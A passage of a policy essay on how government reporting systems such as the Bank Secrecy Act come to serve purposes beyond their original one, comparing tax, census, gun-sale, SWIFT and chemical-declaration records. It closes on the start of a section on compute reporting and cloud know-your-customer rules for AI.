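|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 150 | 48 | Not applicable | Yes |
| Second | 30 | −72 | 28 | Yes |
| Third | 10 | −92 | 8 | Yes |
| Fourth | 1 | −101 | −1 | No |

In the model, the government ends up pursuing three purposes, though only the first justifies building the system. The second and third are together worth 40, and building the system just for them would cost 104, so a legislature considering them in advance would have been right to refuse to build it for those two alone. The model also suggests one reason such systems rarely close, which is that if the first purpose disappears, the other two can keep the system going as long as they are worth at least its running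 costs.

In its 2027 budget request, FinCEN asked for $1 million and four staff to analyse bank reports for signs of child smuggling, trafficking and sexual abuse. Nobody would make thousands of banks report on their customers just to supply a team of four analysts. But since the reports already exist, $1 million seems a reasonable price, and few members of Congress would want to vote against it.

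The cost of a further use can also fall. In a GAO survey of federal investigators, only 27% of those who worked on human trafficking had used BSA reports for it. One likely reason is that the SAR form had no box for trafficking until 2018, and banks described the same conduct in different words. FinCEN planned by September 2026 to give outside users an AI tool that searches the written part of SARs by meaning, which should make reports of trafficking much easier to find. In the model, if the cost c falls from 2 to 0.5, the purpose worth 1 becomes worthwhile too.

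The model leaves out legal barriers. Suppose each later purpose needed a new statute or a judge's approval, at an extra cost of 15. The purpose worth 30 would still go ahead, but not the one worth 10. A legal barrier can therefore block low-value uses while allowing important ones, though it would also block a valuable use that was unpopular.

It also leaves out harm to the people in the reports. If the third purpose harmed bank customers by 12, the country would be worse off by 4, but an agency that paid only the 2 would still gain. Some of this harm reaches people no bank has reported. In *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century*, testimony to a House subcommittee, Anthony (2026) says some banks have left towns near the Mexican border because frequent cross-border payments made customers there expensive to monitor.

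The model also treats the purposes as independent, but one can damage another. Immigrants who fear that a bank will report them may go back to cash, which would leave investigators with less information about tax evasion and drug money. Some new uses, like the Minnesota order, also require new information, which means more work for those who must supply it.

### Who pays, and who can object

In the model, whoever decides to build the system also pays for it. Under the BSA, most of the cost falls on banks and other firms, which can pass it on to customers. Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, puts the cost at $59 billion a year, about 300 times FinCEN's annual appropriation. That estimate comes from LexisNexis, which sells compliance products, and may well be too high, but even a tenth of it would be about 30 times the appropriation.

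GAO directly measured compliance costs at eleven banks and credit unions, which each spent between about $14,000 and $21 million in 2018. These costs were about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and less than 1% at each of the three largest. So the reporting system takes a larger share of expenses at small banks, which have less influence in Washington.

Suppose that in the model, banks pay 95 of the 100 it costs to build the system, so officials see a cost of only 5. The purpose worth 30 would then seem to officials to justify building the system on its own, although the country as a whole would lose 72. Having banks pay probably had a large effect, because Congress never had to find the money by cutting something else. But this is hard to test against the BSA's history, because banks have paid for the system from the start.

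Penalties give banks reason to report too much. GAO found that regulators cited about 23% of the banks they supervised for BSA violations each year from 2015 to 2018, though few of these cases involved serious weaknesses in a compliance programme. Large and regional banks told GAO that they seldom exempt customers from cash reports, because justifying an exemption takes more time and money than filing and carries more risk with regulators. One large bank records the details of people making cash transactions of $500 or more, in case several in one day add up to more than $10,000.

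These incentives help explain why banks filed 4.8 million SARs in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022. They don't explain why officials thought of new uses for the reports, but a database full of reports that banks filed out of caution about ordinary customers is more likely to contain something on whichever group the government becomes interested in next.

Secrecy keeps some of the people who might object from learning about the reports. The customer named in a SAR can't be told about it, and even the prosecutor may not know. Officials told GAO that an investigator can use a SAR to find a suspect's accounts, obtain the statements separately and give the prosecutor only the statements. The defendant's lawyer then has no obvious reason to ask about bank reports. Even customers who find out have little basis to sue, because the Supreme Court held in *Miller* that bank records belong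 to the bank.

The successful lawsuits against the border orders fit this explanation, because they came from businesses, which knew exactly what they had to file. But secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because officials have also found new uses for CTRs, which banks are allowed to tell customers about.

By contrast, a newer reporting duty that the owners of small firms had to meet themselves was largely withdrawn. Legislation that took effect in 2021 required many companies to tell FinCEN who really owned or controlled them. It drew lawsuits and strong opposition from industry, including the accountants' professional body, according to Accounting Today's *FinCEN reduced access to beneficial ownership information*. A small-business group tried to make FinCEN delete the reports it already had. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted about 99% of the companies. GAO found that searches of the reports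 by the six federal agencies in FinCEN's pilot had already fallen sharply in October 2024 and generally stayed low through March 2026.

The comparison supports the idea that people resist reporting when they can see it and pay for it themselves. It is an imperfect test, though, because a new administration wanted to cut regulation, and FinCEN estimated that the change would save the public about $86 billion over ten years. The reports were also so new that few investigators depended on them. CTRs had been in use for decades, and hundreds of agencies would now complain if they disappeared.

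### Did the purposes widen because the reports work?

Officials' simpler explanation is that more investigators wanted bank reports because the reports help catch criminals. Guy Ficco, chief of IRS Criminal Investigation, calls the data "often the first signal that something isn't right" in the agency's *IRS-CI data shows BSA filings are used in nearly all its investigations* (2026).

GAO has the best evidence for this view. It surveyed investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies and estimated that 72% of those who conducted investigations between 2015 and 2018 had used the reports. At least 74% of users said they had no other source for the information, or only a less efficient one. Without a report, finding a suspect's banks and subpoenaing the records can take weeks or months. Agencies with direct access searched the database for about 133,000 cases in 2018, 31% more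 than in 2014.

Suspicious activity reports (SARs) seem to be much more useful than currency transaction reports (CTRs). FinCEN said in 2019 that law enforcement had reviewed at least 60% of all SARs. GAO found that agencies using FinCEN's portal between 2014 and 2023 had opened only about 5.4% of the CTRs filed in those years, though nearly all the agencies it surveyed considered CTRs important. GAO concluded that FinCEN could collect far fewer CTRs without making them less useful. It calculated that raising the threshold in line with inflation, to about $72,880 in 2023, would have eliminated at least 90% of CTRs each year. These figures understate use somewhat, because GAO did not study intelligence agencies and software can check a report that nobody opens, but they still make it hard to argue that most CTRs help anyone.

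The reports are also more useful for some crimes than others. In GAO's survey, 89% of people who worked on fraud had used them for that work, compared with 86% for money laundering, 74% for drug trafficking, 25% for human smuggling and 14% for the spread of weapons of mass destruction. FinCEN reports a similar pattern at the FBI in 2025, where SARs or CTRs were linked to 47.6% of active investigations in the organised drug crime programme but only 15.1% in international terrorism. A link may mean only that a suspect once deposited a lot of cash. Even so, links were less common in the FBI's work on terrorism, the main public justification for the 2001 expansion, than in its work on drugs or financial crime.

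### What does the figure of 275 investigations count?

In May 2026 Anthony, a critic of the BSA, compared the 28.7 million reports that firms filed in the 2025 fiscal year with the "around 275" criminal investigations that the reports had started. Anthony estimated the second figure for only one agency, IRS Criminal Investigation, and assumed, based on earlier years, that the agency had opened 2,631 investigations.

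According to IRS Criminal Investigation's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25*, 11.7% of the agency's new investigations began with a BSA report of some kind. Of those, 89.3% began with a SAR, 9.2% with a CTR and 1.5% with a business's report of a large cash payment. Anthony treats the 11.7% as the share begun by SARs alone, and the total of 275 seems to leave out cases that began with other reports. Anthony also assumed too few investigations. The agency opened 2,792, as The Washington Times (2025) had reported in December. So about 327 investigations began with a BSA report, roughly 292 of them with SARs and 30 with CTRs.

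This correction does little to help the system's defenders. It amounts to one new IRS investigation for about every 16,000 SARs filed that year and one for every 700,000 CTRs. It also means the "first signal" Ficco described came from these reports in fewer than one in eight of his own agency's cases.

However, the figure doesn't count investigations by the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration, Homeland Security Investigations or state police, or cases in which a report helped after the investigation had begun. FinCEN says the FBI arrested 5,957 people "tied to" BSA reports in the same year, but doesn't say how many of those cases began with a report, or whether the reports made any difference. The figure IRS Criminal Investigation prefers has a similar weakness. The main suspect appeared in at least one filing in 88.6% of the cases it opened, but anyone who runs a busy restaurant could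 appear in dozens.

FinCEN also relies on a survey in which 91% of users called the data valuable and 86% said it had helped open a new investigation or examination. FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness. The 86% and the IRS figure of 11.7% could both be true, although Anthony thinks they contradict each other. A user who opened only one case from a report in a year could still answer yes.

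Anthony makes a better point about timing. If reports mostly help after investigators suspect someone, the government could get a warrant for that person's records and leave everyone else's alone. GAO's finding on delays partly answers this, because an investigator with a warrant still has to know which bank to send it to. But a 314(a) search can find the bank without a standing collection of reports on millions of other people. The strongest argument for mass reporting is therefore that some investigations would never have started without it, but there seem to be few such investigations for CTRs.

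IRS Criminal Investigation also published figures on a $20,000 cash threshold. In about two-thirds of the investigations that rested solely on currency transaction reports, the reported cash totaled less than that amount, so the agency might have lost about twenty leads in 2025 if the threshold had been doubled. If doubling it had the same effect on filings as GAO reported for 2018, banks would also have filed about 14 million fewer reports. Other agencies would have lost leads too, but nobody has published how many.

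The reports are useful for some purposes, which partly explains why they spread. But their purposes often widened before anyone had shown that the reports would help. Congress expanded the system in 1986, although GAO had questioned its value five years earlier. In 2001, Congress gave intelligence agencies access to the reports, although no bank had had a good reason to file one on the September 11 hijackers.

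Doubts about value can lead to new uses. In 2019 FinCEN's director said that because the reports were so valuable, agencies should use them as much as possible. GAO had begun a review partly because banks doubted that the benefits justified the costs, and in 2020 it recommended that FinCEN promote the reports to agencies that were not using them. This comes close to Koops's reverse adaptation. The cost model requires only that a use worth 10 can survive when it would never have justified building the system, so the model can hold even if the reports are useful.

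### Did Congress choose this?

Supporters of the system can reply that much of this was ordinary lawmaking. Congress passed a law for four of the six uses in the table above. It has also twice copied the idea behind section 311, first for Russian money laundering and then for fentanyl. FinCEN first used the fentanyl power in June 2025, against three Mexican financial firms. The sponsors of the PATRIOT Act were open about its wider aims. On this view, critics use "function creep" to disparage laws they dislike, and Koops agrees that the term is pejorative.

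This argument is strong for the uses that Congress wrote into law. Legislators may reasonably decide that a system built for one problem should help with another, and the aims of 1970 have no special authority over Congresses elected later. Anyone who treats every later purpose as an abuse would also have to object to using the system to investigate child trafficking, because Patman's committee was mainly worried about Swiss bank accounts.

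The argument is less convincing if it means that Congress knew what it was choosing. The 2020 Act added new purposes and also required Treasury to review the reporting rules and thresholds by January 2022. Treasury had still not reported on that review in July 2024, according to GAO, and Anthony told the House in May 2026 that required statistics on the reports' use were still missing. Members had therefore voted for new uses before learning how well the reports served the old ones. The new purposes were also in Division F of that year's defence authorisation act, and few members would have based their vote on them.

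Voters may not have understood the choice either. In a Cato Institute survey that Anthony cites, 83% of respondents said the government should need a warrant to see their financial records. Cato opposes the BSA, and people might have answered differently if the question had mentioned drug cartels. But the large number of letters opposing the "Know Your Customer" rule in 1999 suggests that many Americans object when they hear about a specific proposal.

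The argument is weakest for export controls and immigration, because Congress did not vote on either use. Neither use was undemocratic, since elected presidents supported both and officials acted under a clause that Congress had written. But Congress would normally have to pass a bill through both houses and get the president's signature to stop a use that the president's own officials had started. At a 2022 hearing, members of both parties told FinCEN that the system needed to change, but the cash threshold was still $10,000 four years later. Congress's failure to stop the newer uses is therefore weak evidence that most of its members wanted them.

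## Which reporting systems kept to their original purpose?

The Bank Secrecy Act can show how a reporting system outgrows its original purpose, but not how often that happens. People who warn about such expansion often start with bank reporting because it is such a clear example, which introduces selection bias. If 95 of every 100 reporting duties kept to their original purpose, the other five would still attract most of the books and hearings, and someone who knew only about those five would expect every new duty to expand too.

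Financial reporting can be compared with five other systems: American tax returns, the census, gun dealers' sales records, European payment data and the chemical industry's declarations under an arms-control treaty. Each has a written limit on what officials may do with the information, and all of these limits except the chemical treaty's have come under serious pressure.

### Tax returns

Before 1976 the president could largely decide which agencies saw people's tax returns. Richard Nixon's White House tried to use returns against political opponents, and Congress responded with section 6103 of the tax code, which keeps returns confidential unless the code allows disclosure. An official who wilfully breaks the rule can go to prison for up to five years, and the taxpayer can sue. In January 2024 Charles Littlejohn, an IRS contractor who had leaked the returns of Donald Trump and thousands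 of other wealthy people, was sentenced to the full five years.

Section 6103 has always allowed some uses of tax information outside tax cases, and Congress has added exceptions for purposes such as child support, student aid and, in 2002, terrorism. Investigators of ordinary crimes usually need a judge's order to read what a taxpayer reported. For some other information, including addresses, a written request is enough, but it must give the taxpayer's name and address. Only officials "personally and directly engaged" in the criminal case may receive the information, and they may not use it for anything else.

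In April 2025 the IRS agreed to share addresses with ICE under this exception, and ICE asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), the IRS compared ICE's file with its own records by computer and sent back 47,289 addresses. It made about 90% of these matches by name and taxpayer number, checking only that the ZIP code field contained a five- or nine-digit number. Some of ICE's entries read "Unknown Address". All the results went to a single ICE employee, who almost certainly was not working on 47,000 investigations.

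The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., has ruled twice on the data-sharing agreement between the IRS and ICE. In February 2026 it refused to block the agreement, because the statute lets criminal investigators have addresses if they request them properly. On 8 September it upheld an order against how the IRS had carried the agreement out. The IRS had not required ICE to supply a real address, and had not limited the results to people working on the cases. The judges dismissed the complaint that the order would hinder investigators as "a gripe with Congress, not the court", as FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026) reported. They also warned officials of "steep civil and criminal consequences" for wilful disclosures.

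A court in Massachusetts has separately barred ICE from using the addresses it already holds. The government argued in August that the sharing is lawful and that the community groups that brought the case have no standing to sue (Shaw 2026). At a hearing in October, the appeal judges suggested that the government's reading of the exception could let it seek nearly anyone's tax returns (Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*).

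The limit in section 6103 worked, but late and only in part. Judges could enforce it because it set conditions they could check against ICE's file, whereas the BSA's purpose clause requires only that a report might be useful. But the IRS had given ICE the addresses before any court acted. ICE may also still ask about named suspects one at a time, so the law gives immigrants some protection from a mass search but very little from an ordinary criminal investigation.

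The IRS also has its own reason to guard the information, since it depends on people to report their income honestly. The Congressional Hispanic Caucus (2026) led 115 members of Congress in a brief arguing that Congress wrote section 6103 partly to encourage honest reporting. Several IRS officials quit over the agreement, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Violated Privacy Law in ICE Data Sharing, Judge Confirms* (2026). Their resignations suggest that some staff took confidentiality seriously, but also left fewer people inside the agency to object to the next request.

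### The census

The Census Bureau first promised secrecy to businesses, which feared that regulators, tax collectors or competitors would see their answers. Soon after 1903, the Secretary of Commerce and Labor ordered the census director to open factories' returns to a bureau that investigated large corporations. The director refused, and the cabinet sided with him (Anderson and Seltzer 2009, *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*). In 1909 Congress wrote the promise into law, but only for businesses.

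Individuals had no statutory protection in the 1910 census and had to rely on a proclamation by President William Howard Taft that the census had nothing to do with taxation, army service or law enforcement. During the First World War, officials argued that the proclamation did not have the force of law, and they used people's answers to find and prosecute men who had failed to register for the draft. Congress extended the statutory protection to individuals in 1929. The following year, the Attorney General agreed that the Census Bureau could refuse to give another agency a list of women living in Rochester, New York.

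The FBI tried to change the law in 1939 so that it and military intelligence could read census answers. The census director, William Lane Austin, organised opposition, and President Franklin Roosevelt agreed not to send the bill to Congress. But after the 1940 election the administration forced Austin to retire. His successor, J. C. Capt, had the plan revived within days of being confirmed. A bill passed the Senate and then stalled in a suspicious House committee until the attack on Pearl Harbor. In March 1942 the Second War Powers Act let the Commerce Secretary give any census record to any agency that wanted it for the war.

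Agencies made at least 31 requests in the first 96 days of the new rules. Most came from the War Production Board, and businesses seem to have accepted that planners needed to know what factories could make. But in the best-known request, in August 1943, the Secret Service asked for a list of all Japanese Americans in Washington, D.C., while investigating reported threats to Roosevelt. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that one man had supposedly talked of killing the president, but he was already in a mental hospital. The bureau supplied names and addresses. Officials denied such disclosures for decades, until researchers found the documents, according to Scientific American's *Confirmed*.

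The disclosure was legal under the wartime act, as Fordham University, where Seltzer worked, has pointed out. Congress had lifted the 1929 rule. The rule came back when the wartime provision lapsed in 1947, and Congress has since strengthened it. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that the government could demand companies' own copies of their census forms, and Congress reversed that result the next year. In 1976 Congress removed most of the remaining authority to release individual answers, according to Anderson. An employee who discloses them now faces up to five years in prison.

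The modern rule on individual answers still protects individuals much better than groups, because an agency may not need names to watch a neighbourhood. In 2004 it became public that the Census Bureau had given the Department of Homeland Security figures on where Arab Americans lived, which EPIC's *Census Privacy* counts as a breach. The figures were totals by ZIP code, with no names, so the rule probably did not forbid sharing them.

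### Gun sales

Since 1968 American gun dealers have had to record every sale, but they keep the records themselves. When police find a gun at a crime scene, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) can trace it without a national list of owners. The ATF uses the serial number to ask the manufacturer which distributor received the gun, then asks the distributor which dealer received it, and finally asks the dealer for the buyer's name.

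In 1978 ATF proposed requiring gun dealers to report their sales every quarter, without naming the buyers. Many gun owners still saw the reports as the start of a registry, and Congress forbade ATF to spend money on the plan or on centralising dealers' records. The Firearms Owners' Protection Act of 1986 bars any new regulation that would move dealers' records to a government facility or set up "any system of registration" of guns, owners or sales. (Machine guns and a few other weapons have had their own registry since 1934.) The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Federal Gun Registry Prohibitions and ATF Record Retention Requirements* (2024) lists two more bans, on building a registry from background checks and on keeping an approved buyer's details for more than 24 hours.

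These laws restrict how the records are kept more than what they can be used for. An official who wanted to use gun data for a new purpose would find it scattered among more than 100,000 licensed businesses.

One large gap is that dealers who close without a successor must send all their records to ATF. ATF held about 297 million images of these records in 2016 and about 1.3 billion in June 2025. Because of the bans, it stores them as images that a computer cannot search by name. Staff find the right file by dealer or serial number and then look through it by hand. In fiscal year 2015, they did this for more than a third of all traces.

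ATF did not always obey the ban on centralising records. GAO's *Firearms Data* (2016), an audit requested by senior Republicans in Congress, examined four of ATF's systems and found violations in two. ATF had gathered electronic files from dealers that had closed on a single ATF server, and deleted them in March 2016, during the audit. It had also kept more than 10,000 names from reports of multiple handgun sales for longer than its own two-year limit. These breaches were real but small for an agency that handles so much of this information, and ATF corrected them once it was audited.

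Gun-rights groups want stricter limits on ATF's records. Pratt (2026), in *Written Testimony* to a Senate committee on behalf of Gun Owners of America, called ATF's files a registry and said the agency should keep no records from closed dealers. In May 2026, ATF proposed destroying those records after 20 or 30 years, partly to "alleviate concerns" about a registry. Parsons (2026), in *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*, published by the gun-control group Everytown, objects that the law already bans a registry and that police would lose leads.

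The figures in ATF's *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026) support part of each argument. Among traces that used closed dealers' files, the share that relied on records over 20 years old fell from 39% in 2011 to 20% in 2025. But the number of traces that relied on these older records rose from 41,652 to 50,869, because ATF was tracing more guns. Destroying everything over 20 years old would start to make the records less useful for the purpose Congress intended.

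A ban on one kind of list may also become less effective over time. Schlangen (2026) argues in *Congress Banned a Gun Registry*, a working paper written as a student, that the debate over ATF's scanned files overlooks what AI can infer. If software can guess who owns guns from other records, the government could learn much of what a registry would contain without creating one.

### European payment data

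SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, used to keep copies of its traffic at a centre in Virginia. Soon after the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury began to subpoena large batches of these messages for its Terrorist Finance Tracking Program. American newspapers revealed this in June 2006. Banks had written the messages to move money, so using them to track terrorist financing already expanded their purpose. The argument in Europe was about preventing a second expansion.

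At the end of 2009, SWIFT reorganised its network and stopped copying intra-European messages to the United States. The US Treasury now needed European consent to obtain them, which gave Europe a strong bargaining position. In February 2010 the European Parliament, which had just acquired a veto over such treaties, rejected a temporary agreement on access by 378 votes to 196. A version with more safeguards took effect that August.

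Under the 2010 agreement, Treasury may use SWIFT data only against terrorism and its financing. Europol, the EU's police agency, must confirm that each request meets the agreement's terms before SWIFT hands over any data. Treasury holds the messages in bulk, but its analysts may search only for people they already have reason to connect with terrorism, and they may not use data mining. Overseers, including one appointed by the European Commission, can question a search as it happens and block it. After five years, Treasury must delete any messages that no search has extracted.

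The protections have weak points. The agreement's definition of terrorism includes some acts that only risk damage to property. Europol also receives leads from the programme, so it has an interest in approving requests. When its data-protection supervisors first inspected its approvals, in November 2010, they found that Treasury's written requests were too general for anyone to check properly, though Europol had approved them all. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the National Security Agency was getting SWIFT data by other means. The Parliament voted narrowly to call for the agreement's suspension, but the Commission said it had found no breach and kept the agreement in force.

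No public evidence shows that Treasury has used the data for tax, drug or ordinary sanctions cases, even though it also runs OFAC and FinCEN. Treasury has a good reason to keep to the original purpose, since Europe can stop supplying the data. But the searches are secret, and the published reviews come from two governments that both want the programme to continue.

### Chemical companies' declarations

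The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, makes companies declare what they do with chemicals that could become weapons. For example, a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of phosgene in a year has to report it. Phosgene was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. American companies send their declarations to BIS, which later drafted the main federal proposals for compute reporting. The government passes the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, which may send inspectors.

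The companies mainly feared that competitors would learn their methods and production capacity. American manufacturers helped shape the treaty's confidentiality rules and then lobbied the Senate to ratify it. The organisation may ask only for information it needs, its staff sign secrecy agreements, and a special commission settles disputes over leaks. A government that receives confidential information from the organisation may use it only in connection with the treaty.

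American law is much looser about the copy that stays in Washington. The 1998 act that put the treaty into effect exempts companies' confidential information from freedom-of-information requests, and officials who leak it face up to five years in prison. But the act also requires the government to share the information with other federal agencies for the enforcement of "any other law". A company's trade secrets are therefore fairly safe from its rivals, but customs or environmental investigators would be allowed to see them. Confidentiality rules can be very strict without limiting what the government itself does with the information.

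There is no well-known case of American officials using declarations in this way. That may be less because the rules prevent it than because annual tonnages of industrial chemicals are of little interest to most investigators, who can often get better information under other laws.

### Which protections went with limits that held?

An organised constituency, in the table below, means a group that knows about the limit and can make officials regret breaking it.

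| System | Narrow purpose clause | Criminal penalties for disclosure | Separate custodian | Outside overseer | Organised constituency | Did the limit hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax returns, since 1976 | Partly: many exceptions, with strict conditions | Yes | Partly: the IRS is also an enforcement agency | Courts | Taxpayer groups, unions, members of Congress | Broken in 2025, then enforced by courts |
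| Census, 1929–1947 | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the administration forced out the director | Weak | Weak | No, Congress lifted it in 1942 |
| Census, since 1947 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Courts and Congress | Businesses, civil-rights groups | Apparently, for individual answers |
| Gun sales, since 1986 | No, a ban on central records instead | None in the 1986 ban | Yes, the dealers | GAO and Congress | Very strong | Yes, with lapses |
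| SWIFT data, since 2010 | Yes | None in the agreement | Partly: Treasury holds copies | Europol and appointed overseers | European Parliament | Apparently |
| Chemical declarations, since 1997 | In the treaty, but not in American law | Yes | Partly: BIS holds the American copy | A disputes commission | Chemical industry | Hardly tested |
| Bank reports, since 1970 | No | Yes, for SARs | No, FinCEN serves the users | Weak | Banks, mostly over cost | No |

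These five cases can't show how often reporting systems keep to their original purpose. They are famous because people fought over them, and a system that nobody ever tried to misuse would not be on the list. With so few cases and this many possible explanations, some of the pattern could easily be chance. The word "apparently" is in the last column because one or two of the successes may be failures that nobody has found yet. It took more than sixty years for anyone to prove that the Census Bureau had given names to the Secret Service.

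Criminal penalties are the least useful feature for distinguishing the limits that held from those that didn't. They existed for the census in 1942, and they exist for SARs. A FinCEN official went to prison in 2021 for giving SARs to a journalist. Such penalties deter leaks, but they don't apply to an official who passes the same reports to another agency under a lawful order.

A narrow clause seems more useful, provided that somebody outside the agency can enforce it. The tax case depended on a few exact words about addresses and who may receive them. The census rule of 1929 was at least as clear, but Congress removed it during an emergency, when the census director also wanted it gone. Austin's resistance shows that a separate custodian can delay such a change, in that case by about two years. A custodian is stronger when the government can't replace it. Roosevelt could retire Austin, but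 no president can replace thousands of gun dealers or SWIFT, a cooperative in Belgium.

Whether a system had an organised constituency best explains whether it kept to its original purpose. Gun owners and the European Parliament both closely watched the limits on how records could be used, and could punish a breach by cutting ATF's budget or ending SWIFT's deliveries of data. Japanese Americans had no such power in 1943, when the government was holding most of them in camps. Bank customers named in a suspicious activity report don't know there is anything to object to. But a constituency protects only what it cares about. The chemical industry bargained to protect its trade secrets and did not contest the exception for police, and the gun groups that prevented a registry are now asking ATF to destroy records that detectives still use.

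## Has compute reporting already moved from one purpose to another?

Compute reporting is much newer than bank reporting. Since January 2021, American officials have drafted several orders and proposals that would have required cloud companies or AI developers to tell the government about large amounts of compute. Most never took full effect. One that did is a rule that BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, issued in November 2026 to stop Chinese companies from renting American AI chips in other countries. The bureau that was planning compute reports for AI safety in 2024 now regulates compute for export control. That could mean the purpose of compute reporting has expanded, or BIS may simply have issued separate rules for separate problems.

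### What would a compute report contain?

Training an AI model means performing many arithmetic operations on specialised chips. If a start-up rented 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, from a cloud company for ninety days, its bill would show 21.6 million chip-hours, because cloud companies charge by the hour for each chip. An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, which is common in training. At full speed, the rented chips would perform about 7.7 × 10^25 operations in total. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and at 40% utilisation the total would be about 3.1 × 10^25.

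A cloud company can therefore estimate each customer's compute from its own billing records, which is the main reason to think compute is easy to observe. Egan and Heim (2023) stress in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the provider doesn't need to look at the customer's code or data. Compute is also hard to hide, because few companies make the best chips and a building that holds thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small town.

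The provider has a much harder time telling what the chips are doing, because training a new model and running an existing one for millions of users both take a lot of compute. How the customer wants the chips connected is a clue but not proof. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see the customer's data. A customer could split a training run among several providers, much as depositors split cash to stay under $10,000. A company that owns its data centre has no provider to report it, so a rule would have to make the company report itself. Some models that could help with chemical or biological weapons need so little compute that no sensible threshold would catch them.

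### A proposal borrowed from the banks

In a paper, Janet Egan, then at Harvard Kennedy School, and Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that the government make cloud companies run KYC checks on their largest customers. They openly modeled the proposal on the Bank Secrecy Act. The duty would start at roughly the amount of compute used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, so it would affect only a handful of customers. The provider would verify the customer's registration, directors and real owners, including the owners' home addresses and dates of birth. It would also ask what the compute was for and watch for use that didn't fit the answer.

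The provider would also report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile to the government. Egan and Heim suggested some possible warning signs:

- a name on OFAC's sanctions list or BIS's Entity List;
- strong links to a "country of concern";
- money from an unclear source;
- a request for far more compute than the leading models normally need.

Only the last of these has much to do with whether the model itself might be dangerous. The others are familiar from compliance work at banks.

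Export control was part of Egan and Heim's case from the beginning. They wanted to close a gap in American rules, which stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips but not from renting them through the cloud. They opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers because it would take business from American cloud companies and encourage China to build its own supply. They preferred to restrict only companies on the Entity List and to use KYC to learn more about the rest. Unlike an exported chip, cloud access can be withdrawn at any time.

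Egan and Heim also expected the government to attach further rules to the same checks, such as safety standards for developers if Congress ever made those compulsory. They called the scheme a "flexible foundation". In the earlier cost model, several purposes would share the building cost of 100 from the start, which is a good reason to build the system. But if a government adopted the proposal and then used it against Chinese companies, that would not be function creep, because Egan and Heim had recommended that use.

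### The federal rules from 2021 to 2026

| Date | Measure | Stated purpose | Legal authority | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Executive order on cloud customers' identity | Stop foreign hackers from using American servers | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | BIS proposed rules three years later |
| October 2023 | Executive order on AI | Safe and secure AI | Defense Production Act, plus emergency powers for foreign customers | Revoked in January 2025 |
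| January 2024 | BIS proposal on cloud customers | Catch hackers, and foreigners training AI that could help them | Emergency powers | Unfinished when the 2023 order ended |
| September 2024 | BIS proposal on AI developers and large clusters | National defence and AI safety | Defense Production Act | Unfinished when the 2023 order ended |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Keep advanced AI from hostile users | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Never enforced, formally rescinded in November 2026 |
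| January 2026 | Remote Access Security Act | Let BIS control access to chips through the cloud | Would amend the 2018 act | Passed the House, still before the Senate that summer |
| November 2026 | BIS rule on remote access | Keep Chinese and some other companies from using American chips abroad | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | In force since 19 November |

President Trump signed the first order on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. Foreign hackers were renting American servers, often under false names, and moving on before investigators could trace them. The order, which was not aimed at AI safety, directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. It relied on the same emergency law as most sanctions and copied a good deal from section 311 of the PATRIOT Act. If Commerce found "reasonable grounds"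 to act against a foreign country or person, it could choose "special measures", such as barring their cloud accounts.

President Biden's order of October 2023 was the first to require reports because of what an AI model might be able to do. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about the training, the measures to protect the finished model from theft, and the results of safety tests. No developer was then known to have used that many operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data. Companies also had to report the location and size of any computing cluster that could perform 10^20 operations a second.

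Biden based these duties on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law meant to secure supplies for the armed forces. BIS had long used it to survey military suppliers. Critics in industry and the Republican party thought the order stretched the law too far. Congress had not passed the law with AI safety in mind, so the first compute reporting for AI safety was already a new use of it.

Biden also expanded Trump's plan for cloud companies, which would now have to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. BIS proposed both parts in January 2024. Cloud companies would have to identify their foreign customers and report such training within fifteen days. Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, presented the proposal partly as a way to keep China from training models on American servers. By then the plan for catching hackers was also meant partly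 to serve AI safety and export control, and nobody had yet filed a report under it.

In September 2024, after testing the questions in a pilot survey, BIS proposed making developers and cluster owners report every quarter. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but left his own order on hackers in place. BIS had not finished either rule by then.

The AI Diffusion Rule came out five days before the revocation. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions for close allies and small quantities. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* says the rule aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving it to buyers who accepted certain safety and security conditions. The rule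 also restricted exports of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if the developer kept them private and had used at least 10^26 operations to train the model. That threshold came from Biden's safety order. After protests from industry and allied governments, BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

### Renting a chip without exporting it

BIS advised in January 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity to a customer was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy H100s could therefore rent them in Malaysia.

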